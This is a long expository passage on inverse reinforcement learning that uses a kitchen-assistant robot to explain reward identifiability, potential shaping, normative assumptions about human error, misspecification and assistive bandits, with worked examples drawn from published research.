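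Putting both vessels on the low shelf lets the robot tell the two candidates apart. The resident now takes the plastic cup with probability 88% under the first candidate and 12% under the second. One observation shifts the odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4, towards the first candidate if the resident takes plastic and towards the second if they take glass. Three mornings with the same choice shift them by a factor of about 400. No amount of watching in the old kitchen could have shifted the odds, because both candidates predicted the same choices there.

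The two candidates also belong to a larger family of possible preferences. The resident can value the glass at any number g, and as long as the penalty for reaching for it is also g, the resident behaves the same way while the glass is on the top shelf.

### Which differences matter

Ng and Russell described this ambiguity exactly in 2000, for a person who always takes the best action. As Amin and Singh restate their theorem, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

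(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by following the policy. The inequality therefore means that the person could not gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

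Each inequality is a linear constraint on the rewards, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour form a region with flat sides. There are usually infinitely many of them, and they always include the one that gives 0 to everything, because a person with nothing to gain has no reason to act differently. Much of the early work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) used rules of thumb to pick one reward function from the region, but these rules give no evidence that the person has that reward function.

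Some of the ambiguity is impossible to remove but harmless. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the optimal policies, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*.

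*Experimental unidentifiability* is the kind that can lead a robot to bring the wrong cup. It arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. The two candidates for the resident's reward function are an example, and moving the glass is a second experiment that distinguishes them.

If people always choose optimally, someone who is indifferent to every outcome may act in any way, including exactly as a person with strong preferences would, so no experiment can rule out indifference. Boltzmann rationality makes indifference easier to detect, because it implies that an indifferent person chooses at random. It also lets the robot measure how much the resident cares. If β is 2, taking plastic on 88% of mornings means that the two options differ in value by 1. But the robot must know β, because with β = 1,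 a difference of 2 would produce the same 88%.

### Moving reward from one step to another

When a task takes several steps, another kind of ambiguity appears. It goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping changes the reward on each step by adding the discounted potential of the state the person enters and subtracting the potential of the state they leave. These terms cancel from one step to the next, so the total reward changes only by an amount that depends on where the person started. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics.

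Suppose that picking up a cup gives the resident no reward, drinking from it on the next step gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Picking up the cup then has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the state "cup in hand" has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for picking up the cup becomes 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the reward for drinking becomes 1 − 100 = −99. The value of picking up the cup is still 90 + 0.9 × (−99) = 0.9. The new reward function describes somebody who loves holding a cup and hates drinking from it, but it produces exactly the same behaviour as thirst.

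The reward function with the large numbers does no harm if the robot plans with the same discount factor. If the robot gives future rewards slightly more weight, using a factor of 0.95, it calculates the value of picking up the cup as 90 + 0.95 × (−99) = −4.05. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot leaves the cup and the resident stays thirsty.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is. They used a model closely related to Boltzmann rationality, in which a person maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied. They proved that, for a given policy, one can choose any value for each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both the policy and those values. A simple count makes this plausible. In a world with 50 states and 4 actions, a reward function that depends on the state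 and action consists of 200 numbers. The policy provides only 150 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 50 free numbers, one for each state.

Behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of its value comes immediately and how much comes later. An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to choose a split between the two. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods do this by tacitly assuming that the person ignores the future.

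### When help changes the odds

A robot's help can turn a harmless ambiguity into a harmful one. Suppose the resident reaches up for a biscuit tin near the edge of the top shelf. Half the time the tin comes down into their hand, which the designers call a success, and half the time it slides to the back of the shelf. The task then ends. Not reaching is worth 0.

The robot can help by steadying the resident's arm, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 95%. The table gives the value of reaching under three reward functions.

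| Reward if the tin comes down | Reward if it slides back | Value of reaching at 50% | Value at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Someone with the first reward function wants a biscuit. Someone with the second may be reaching for the exercise, and someone with the third may want the tin out of temptation's way. All three reach equally often while they are on their own, so the log can't show which of them the robot is watching. Help nearly doubles the value of reaching for the first person and destroys most of it for the third. (In a real kitchen the resident might try again after the tin slid back. That would point to the first reward function, provided that they want the same thing on the second try.)

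Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′ of an action without changing the average. They proved that, for a Boltzmann-rational person whose β is known, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if some combination of S′-redistribution and potential shaping turns one into the other.

If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order. A robot can therefore pick any of them and still find the best policy.

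Skalse and Abate proved that if redistributing reward doesn't change behaviour under one set of dynamics, that behaviour can't guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies under any other set. This applies both to people who always choose the best action and to Boltzmann-rational people. On a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how differently two reward functions rank policies, the reward functions that fit any given behaviour can differ by as much as 1 under the new dynamics. The same is true when the discount factor changes, except in worlds where actions don't affect what happens next.

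The change in dynamics can be arbitrarily small and can affect just one state. Suppose one candidate gives 200 if the tin comes down and −198 if it slides back, and another reverses these values. At a success rate of 50%, reaching is worth 1 under both. At 51%, it is worth 4.98 under the first and −2.98 under the second, so a change of one percentage point makes reaching worthwhile under only one of them.

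These worst-case results show that nobody can guarantee successful transfer from behaviour alone, but they don't show that transfer always fails. A designer who knows that neither outcome is worth less than 0 or more than 2 can rule out rewards like 200. With that limit, a success rate of 51% puts the value of reaching between 0.98 and 1.02, so the ambiguity hardly matters. At a success rate of 95%, the value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. Sensible limits on the rewards therefore protect a robot against small changes in dynamics, but not against the large changes an assistive robot is meant to make.

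Skalse and Abate also discuss a stricter limit, in which the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the outcome. Redistribution is then impossible, and their theorems about new dynamics no longer apply. This limit alone doesn't restore identifiability, because Cao and colleagues used this type of reward function and their result still leaves one free number for each state. The limit would also have to be true of the resident, and someone who reaches for a biscuit tin very likely cares whether they get it.

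### Watching under different conditions

Cao and colleagues found a way to remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two people who have the same reward function but different discount factors, or who live in environments with different dynamics. If the two situations differ in the right way, all the reward functions that fit both policies are the same except for an added constant.

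In the example of the cup with the large potential, the thirsty person and the person who loves holding cups behave identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.95, the thirsty person still picks up the cup, but the other person no longer does. An observer who saw how they behaved at both discount factors could tell them apart.

Cao and colleagues call the condition *value-distinguishing*. Roughly, a change to the rewards that leaves behaviour the same in one situation must alter it in the other, unless the change only adds a constant. The condition can be written as a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of state and action and two unknowns for each state. It usually holds if the person's actions have sufficiently varied effects.

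A household robot would probably struggle to use two discount factors. Nobody can adjust a resident's patience at will, and two residents who differ in patience but want exactly the same things would be rare. The theory also assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, and people may not discount this way. Much behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number.

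Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile beforehand: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying the membership, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate proved that for people who discount in any other way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy, even when the observer correctly models how they discount.

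Changing the dynamics is more practical. The robot can move a cup to another shelf, or give the resident a grabbing tool that makes reaching for the tin succeed 95% of the time. With the tool and β = 2, a resident who wants the tin down will reach for it about 98% of the time, and one who wants it at the back will reach for it about 55% of the time. Without the tool, both would reach for it 88% of the time.

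Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. In the tin example, the robot finds the difference between the two outcome rewards by dividing the change in the value of reaching by the change in the success rate. Suppose its estimate of the change in value is off by 0.15, about the error that a hundred observed choices leave in a single value. If the success rate rose from 50% to 95%, the error in that difference is 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33. If it rose only to 51%, the error is 15.

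This assumes that the resident wants the same things in both environments. If they enjoy using the new tool, or feel embarrassed by it, the robot is comparing two situations with different reward functions.

### Who chooses the tasks

A robot needs few demonstrations if it can choose the conditions for them. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in each task into a known part, such as a bonus for parking the car, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as consideration for other drivers. If the robot can set both the environment and the known part, it can find the unknown part by a kind of binary search.

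In every state, the person can stay for good or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to the state's reward for staying. If the person stays, the total must be at least 0, and if they leave, it must be at most 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

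This wouldn't work in any home, because the robot would have to put the resident into any situation it liked and offer bonuses in the units of the resident's own reward function, and the resident would have to respond optimally every time. The robot could try a cruder version, such as asking whether the resident would give up a biscuit to drink from the glass, but it would first need to know how much the resident values a biscuit.

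Amin and colleagues also studied the more realistic case in which the learner doesn't choose its tasks and the person gives a demonstration only when it proposes a bad policy. The learner keeps a region of possible reward functions, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts on the one at the centre. Each mistake rules out at least half of the region, and the learner then fits the smallest possible stretched ball around what is left. With ten features (the numbers that determine the reward), each mistake shrinks the ball's volume by at least 4%.

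The learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of features and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. With ten features and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 690, and the theorem's bound is a constant multiple of that. A real learner may make far fewer mistakes.

The algorithm may never learn what the person wants. If the task is the same every day, it copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing further about the reward function. A kitchen robot could work faultlessly for years and be no better prepared for a change than it was after the first demonstration.

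The method requires a person who can recognize a bad proposal and demonstrate a better one. The resident can recognize a bad proposal, but their arm is too weak for some of the demonstrations. They can't show the robot how they would take down the glass if they were stronger.

### Recent work on transfer

Research in 2026 has moved from whether an inferred reward can transfer to how much data this takes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. It first goes through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well across the list.

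In one experiment, a simulated expert walked through mazes with 49 squares and up to three places worth reaching. A learner that chose among 100 mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The learner that chose often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the remaining squares were all worth the same. The kitchen robot could learn in a similar way from a morning when both vessels are in the dishwasher.

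In a test by Villin and colleagues, IRL did better in new situations than copying the expert's actions only when the learner had seen the expert in several different worlds. This qualifies the usual case for IRL, which is that an inferred reward function carries over to new situations better than a habit does. Each learner trained on small random worlds, then acted in 1,000 new ones, and was scored by how much reward it lost in the worst case, multiplied by 100. When the training worlds differed from one another in irregular ways, the learner that chose its own demonstrations from the start lost 12.6, and the one that took the worlds in turn lost 19.6. IRL from a single world lost 24.4, more than the 20.0 lost by a program that copied the expert's actions in a single world.

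Villin and colleagues also proved that the loss in an environment outside the list has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that no environment on the list reveals, so further demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. Their guarantees assume that the learner knows which features the reward depends on and how consistently the expert chooses, and their experts were programs that fitted the behavioural model exactly. The approach makes sense only where changing the environment is easy compared with getting a demonstration. Rearranging a resident's cups is easy enough, although residents may object to having their kitchen reorganized so that a robot can learn their preferences.

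*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that only has demonstrations from one environment, such as drivers on a test track, and must act in another, such as city streets. The demonstrations don't determine the reward, so Hao and colleagues first make an assumption, called a normalization, that gives the reward a definite value to transfer. A simple normalization is that a particular action, such as doing nothing, earns 0 in every state.

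Estimating the reward from the first environment and then planning with it in the second carries any errors in the estimate directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the main effect of one important source of error. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their theory.

Better statistics don't make it possible to check the normalization, however. In the kitchen, doing nothing is presumably worse for a thirsty resident than for one who has just had a drink. A robot that assigns 0 to doing nothing in both cases can still reproduce the resident's behaviour perfectly in the old kitchen, then choose wrongly once its arm has changed what is possible. The error bounds also require the demonstrations to cover the situations that the new policy will lead to, and the log contains no demonstrations with a cupboard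 that the resident can't open.

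## Why the inference depends on assumptions about human error

Moving the glass to the low shelf let the kitchen robot work out whether the resident preferred glass, but only because the robot already had a correct model of how the resident's preferences lead to choices. Without that model, the robot couldn't tell whether a resident who reached for the glass liked glass, or disliked it and kept making the same mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine both the behavioural model and the reward function, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

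### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns what the person wants into behaviour, and it includes their skill, false beliefs and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. Boltzmann rationality with β = 2 is one planner, and choosing well but forgetting that the top shelf exists is another.

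To isolate the problem, "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation. The robot only has to split this policy into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The paper's first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with the policy, because there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. A resident who always takes the plastic cup might want glass, or want the kitchen to burn down, if their planner ignores what they want and reaches for plastic.

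Acting on the wrong reward function can lead to very bad outcomes. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it a regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) of at least half the worst possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the robot must bring either a plastic or a glass vessel. If it brings plastic, it could lose 2, because the resident may value plastic at −1 and glass at 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, which is the lowest limit the robot can guarantee, and it could do that without watching the resident.

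Most of the planners behind this result don't describe any real person. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of the endless theories that fit their data, but the same preference wouldn't rule out every absurd explanation here, because some absurd pairs are very simple and fit the resident's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What the resident would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
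| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the resident does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, slips included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the resident does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always chooses the worst |

A robot that believed the indifferent account would have no reason to act. On the greedy account, if the resident spills the water, that is as good as drinking it. On the anti-greedy account, the robot should stop the resident from doing whatever they are about to do.

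Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to become a program for the policy. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three absurd pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines would be "give 1 if the action is the one the policy takes, and 0 otherwise" and "take the action with the highest number". The shortest programs for the absurd pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour.

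Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If every reward changes sign and the planner seeks the lowest total instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same. A program that finds the smallest number is about as short as one that finds the largest. So the explanation that a resident loves plastic and chooses sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that they hate plastic and pick what they like least.

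### Why more kitchens don't help

Observing the resident in different environments doesn't reduce this ambiguity. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument can already include what the resident would do in every kitchen the robot could set up, so running those experiments would add no information. If the robot moves the glass to the low shelf and the resident takes it, the resident could be a sensible planner who likes glass or a perverse planner who dislikes it, and both explanations predict the same behavior in every other kitchen.

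The argument about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the resident is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a gap in the proof, but a robot's designers could not use it. In ordinary languages the steps that build the absurd pairs are short, and to design a language that favoured the sensible account, they would first have to know what that account was.

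A preference for simplicity misleads the robot only if the sensible pair is at least as long as the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer. A sensible account must give the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about both between and within cultures. Thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

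These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, which may also be very long. If people really do pursue goals by an imperfect procedure, the shortest description of their behaviour might consist of those goals and that procedure. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines. The same style of argument would count against physics, where "everything happens as it happens" is a law that fits all the data, and few physicists would worry about that.

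The comparison with physics is only partly fair. Any pair that fits is good enough for predicting what the resident will do, but the robot has to serve the reward function while avoiding the planner's mistakes, so it must be able to tell the two apart. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would be about as short. The conjecture is unproved, but even if it were false, simplicity would be a poor guide to what the resident wants.

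### Who decides what counts as a mistake

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let a robot infer the rest.

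Modest assumptions rule out many accounts of a resident's behaviour. The perverse resident is ruled out if people do what is better for them more often than what is worse, and the indifferent one if people want something. Ruling out the greedy account takes a further assumption, such as that people care about results, like having a drink, and not about the movements they make. Each assumption still leaves similar accounts possible, such as a resident who chooses sensibly on weekdays and acts by reflex at weekends.

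The assumptions matter most where sensible people could disagree. Suppose the resident smokes, and would keep smoking in every situation the robot could arrange. The robot could infer that the resident values smoking, or that the resident is addicted and doesn't value it, and both explanations may predict the same behavior. Most people would choose between them using what they know about addiction. The designers have to make that choice before the robot can determine whether to offer the resident a cigarette.

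Observing a person's reasoning would help, but it would also require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think he will because he is so confident. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell which, but only after identifying which part was her estimate of who would win and which part was her preference.

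The robot's designers usually choose the assumptions, for example by adopting Boltzmann rationality. The resident has a better claim to choose, because the robot will be sorting their behaviour into wants and mistakes. But people's views of their own rationality are unstable. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. This instability is a better reason to let residents revise the assumptions later than to exclude them from the choice.

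The designers' assumption about human error also affects how much control the robot takes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a robot that maximizes the reward of someone who plans imperfectly gains by overriding that person's decisions, if it can. The more error the designers assume, the more often the robot has grounds to overrule the person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination.

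### How wrong a standard model can be

A designer who accepts that people mostly choose sensibly still has to write down a formula for how they choose, and the formula will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. A designer who adds assumptions can in principle learn the formula from data, but an early attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019 ran into serious practical difficulties.

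Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They ask whether a robot that fits the wrong model to unlimited data still infers a good enough reward function. Their weaker standard requires the inferred function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, while the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

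The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error by either standard. Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more by the weaker standard, under which the person need only take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β.

An example with three vessels shows the difference between the standards. Suppose the resident takes the plastic cup on 80% of mornings and otherwise grabs the steel mug or the glass without looking, 10% each. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that plastic is best. It also infers that the mug and the glass are equally good, because the resident takes them equally often. If the glass is a keepsake that the resident would hate to see used, the second inference is badly wrong. The error does no harm while the plastic cup is available, but if the cup breaks,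 a robot that has never seen the resident choose without it may well bring the keepsake.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose the resident has hand exercises to do, which cost 1 in effort and bring a benefit of 1.6 on the next step. The resident discounts by 0.5, so exercising is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = −0.2, and with β = 2 they exercise on 40% of days. A robot that knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 explains the same behaviour by a benefit of 0.89. Planning with 0.9, it sees no point in reminding the resident to exercise. With the true benefit, the exercises would be worth 0.44 on the robot's own reckoning. (Whether the resident's impatience is a preference to respect or a mistake to correct is another normative question.)

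Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They add that the result concerns exact agreement, and that a nearly correct discount factor presumably gives nearly correct policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces exact agreement with a distance between reward functions. Even with this measure, in all but the most trivial worlds, the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification once the required accuracy passes a certain level.

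### Good predictions and wrong wants

Designers can't compare an inferred reward function with the real one, so they usually test a behavioural model by how well it predicts. Suppose the resident does dull exercises for 99 days in order to lift a kettle on day 100. A robot that infers that the resident enjoys the exercises predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A robot that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the resident plans might predict only 97. The first robot scores higher, but once it has an arm that can lift the kettle, it will leave the resident to keep exercising instead of lifting the kettle for them.

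Experiments with people show that a better behavioural model can improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead fitted several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and let the mixture depend on the situation.

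On new episodes, the method's top prediction matched the participant's action 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% in the driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. Programs that only copied the participants did better, at 69% and 79%, but they produce no reward function.

The reward functions changed little. Those inferred by the new method had a correlation with the standard method's of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of a single method. This suggests that the standard method's rewards were not just a product of its assumption about foresight. But the similarity can't show that either set is right, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards and both methods assume that people broadly pursue what they want.

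The experiment also shows why it is useful to separate what people want from how they plan. Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing task into ten kinds of situation. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, yet participants stood still more often in six. They presumably wanted to cross and were waiting for a gap. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models a different human limit, inferring from people's behaviour how their attention is biased.

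### When mistakes are informative

A person's irrationality can help a robot that models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated people, because experimenters can't assign biases to real people or look up their true rewards. To create each bias, the researchers changed one part of a rational planner's calculation. Some simulated people were optimistic about their chances, while others overrated their control over events or looked only a few steps ahead.

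In small random worlds, every type of bias except one, in how people perceive gains and losses, had some strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Irrational behaviour can be more informative because it sometimes varies more with what the person wants. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever their taste for speed, but a short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A robot given the driver's planning horizon and four possible reward functions assigned the true one a geometric mean probability of about 50% for the most short-sighted driver and 25%, the same as guessing, for the far-sighted driver.

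The benefit depends on having the right model of human error. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than the beliefs it started with. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

A rough model was often enough to avoid the worst errors. A robot given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a robot whose model had the wrong form of short-sightedness. The robot still needed a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

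Training language models on people's choices between answers raises the same issue. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual methods assume people choose rationally, although researchers have documented that framing, anchoring and the order of the options affect people's choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes countering such biases by changing how rational the method assumes people are.

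### People who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes a person chooses badly because they haven't tried the alternatives. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot, which sees only these requests, decides which arm to pull. The person then experiences the result.

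Suppose a robot chooses which tea to bring a resident. If the resident knows which tea they like and occasionally asks for the wrong one, the robot can bring whichever tea they have asked for most often, and its expected total regret stays finite however long this goes on. The same rule can fail if the resident is still learning what they like. They might try a new tea once, get a bad cup and go back to the familiar one. Because they have asked for the familiar tea most often, the robot then brings it every day, and the resident never tries the new one again, even if they would have come to prefer it.

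A robot that allows for the resident's learning can avoid this by offering each tea again at increasingly long intervals and otherwise bringing the most requested one. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot's average regret per round falls to zero if the resident requests the tea that has been best on average so far more often than any other.

They also trained robots to assist simulated learners over 50 rounds with four arms, each of which paid 1 or 0. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

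| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows the best arm but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a win, another arm after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |

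For three of these four learners, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no robot. The wrong model of learning could also do harm, as when a robot trained for the stay-or-switch learner left the first type of learner 0.60 worse off. But the robot trained for the first type helped all four, so an imperfect model of learning may still be worth having.

The stay-or-switch learner benefited most, although its strategy works poorly for someone choosing alone. Each request shows the robot whether the last arm gave a reward, so the robot can learn as efficiently as if it had observed the rewards itself. People who respond clearly to the rewards they get may be easier to help than people who choose well. However, the learners were all simple programs, and their situation never changed between rounds. Real people may learn differently from all of these programs.

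### Inferring preferences from a room

A robot with no record of people's past choices can still learn about their preferences from the state of their home. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its example, Alice sends a robot to a door, and the shortest path goes through a vase that nobody has told the robot to avoid. The intact vase suggests that Alice cares about it, since she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't.

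The algorithm considers what Alice might have done before the robot arrived and finds the reward function that makes the present state of the room most likely. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot has an accurate model of how the world works. States that take effort to produce are the most informative. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples, because someone had to pick them. Dust on the vase suggests very little about what she wants, because it would gather under almost any reward function.

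Suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase in a walkway has a 5% chance of breaking it each week. The vase would survive a year with probability 0.95⁵², or about 7%. If a careful person never breaks it, finding it intact after a year multiplies the odds that Alice cares about it by about 14. In a corner where the weekly chance is 0.1%, the vase would survive the year 95% of the time even if she didn't care, so the robot learns almost nothing. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's tests, the robot likewise learned little about a vase that stood far from Alice's likely paths.

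If Alice asks the robot to clean a messy room, her request shows that she wants it tidy, but the state of the room suggests that she doesn't mind the mess. In their tests, Shah and Krasheninnikov added the reward function for the request to the one inferred from the room, with a weight that the designer sets. They say that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask her about it.

The inference assumes that the resident could have arranged the room differently. The resident with the weak arm has left the glass on the top shelf for years, and the dust behind the sofa because they can't move the sofa. A robot that assumes they could easily have changed these things will infer that they like them as they are. This is an error about the dynamics, which none of the standard behavioural models tolerates. It is most likely in the homes of disabled people, where other people may have arranged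 many of the things.

A correct description of the resident's abilities would prevent the false conclusion, but the room would still give no evidence of where they want the glass.

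## What makes an action unforeseen

Suppose the kitchen robot also clears up, which it learned from several months of watching the resident take cups and glasses to the sink after finishing with them. One evening the resident drops a tablet into a glass of water, leaves it on the table to dissolve and goes to answer the phone. The robot pours the medicine down the sink and washes the glass.

The designers would probably call this unforeseen. People use the word in at least four different senses, some of which excuse the designers much more than others.

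### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

An action may be unforeseen because the situation was *absent from the training data*. You can check this by searching the robot's log, but the result depends on how you describe the situation. A search for glasses of dissolved medicine may find none, while a search for glasses of clear liquid on a table finds forty that look the same in the robot's camera images. Absence isn't a fault in itself, since people want a robot to clear a newly bought mug even though that is also outside its data.

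Sometimes "unforeseen" means that *the designers did not predict the action*. This depends on what the designers thought about, not on what the log contains. If the robot had watched the resident leave medicine on the table six times, the case would be in the data, but designers who never looked at the data would still be surprised. They could also have predicted the accident without any data, by thinking about what people keep in glasses.

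Calling an action "unforeseeable" is a much stronger claim than calling it unforeseen, because it means that nobody taking reasonable care could have predicted it. The medicine doesn't qualify, because a home carer asked what might be in a glass near a disabled person would think of medicine within a minute. Changing the story so that it does qualify is surprisingly hard. If the tablet came onto the market after the robot did, the designers couldn't have known about that tablet, but they knew that people dissolve tablets in water.

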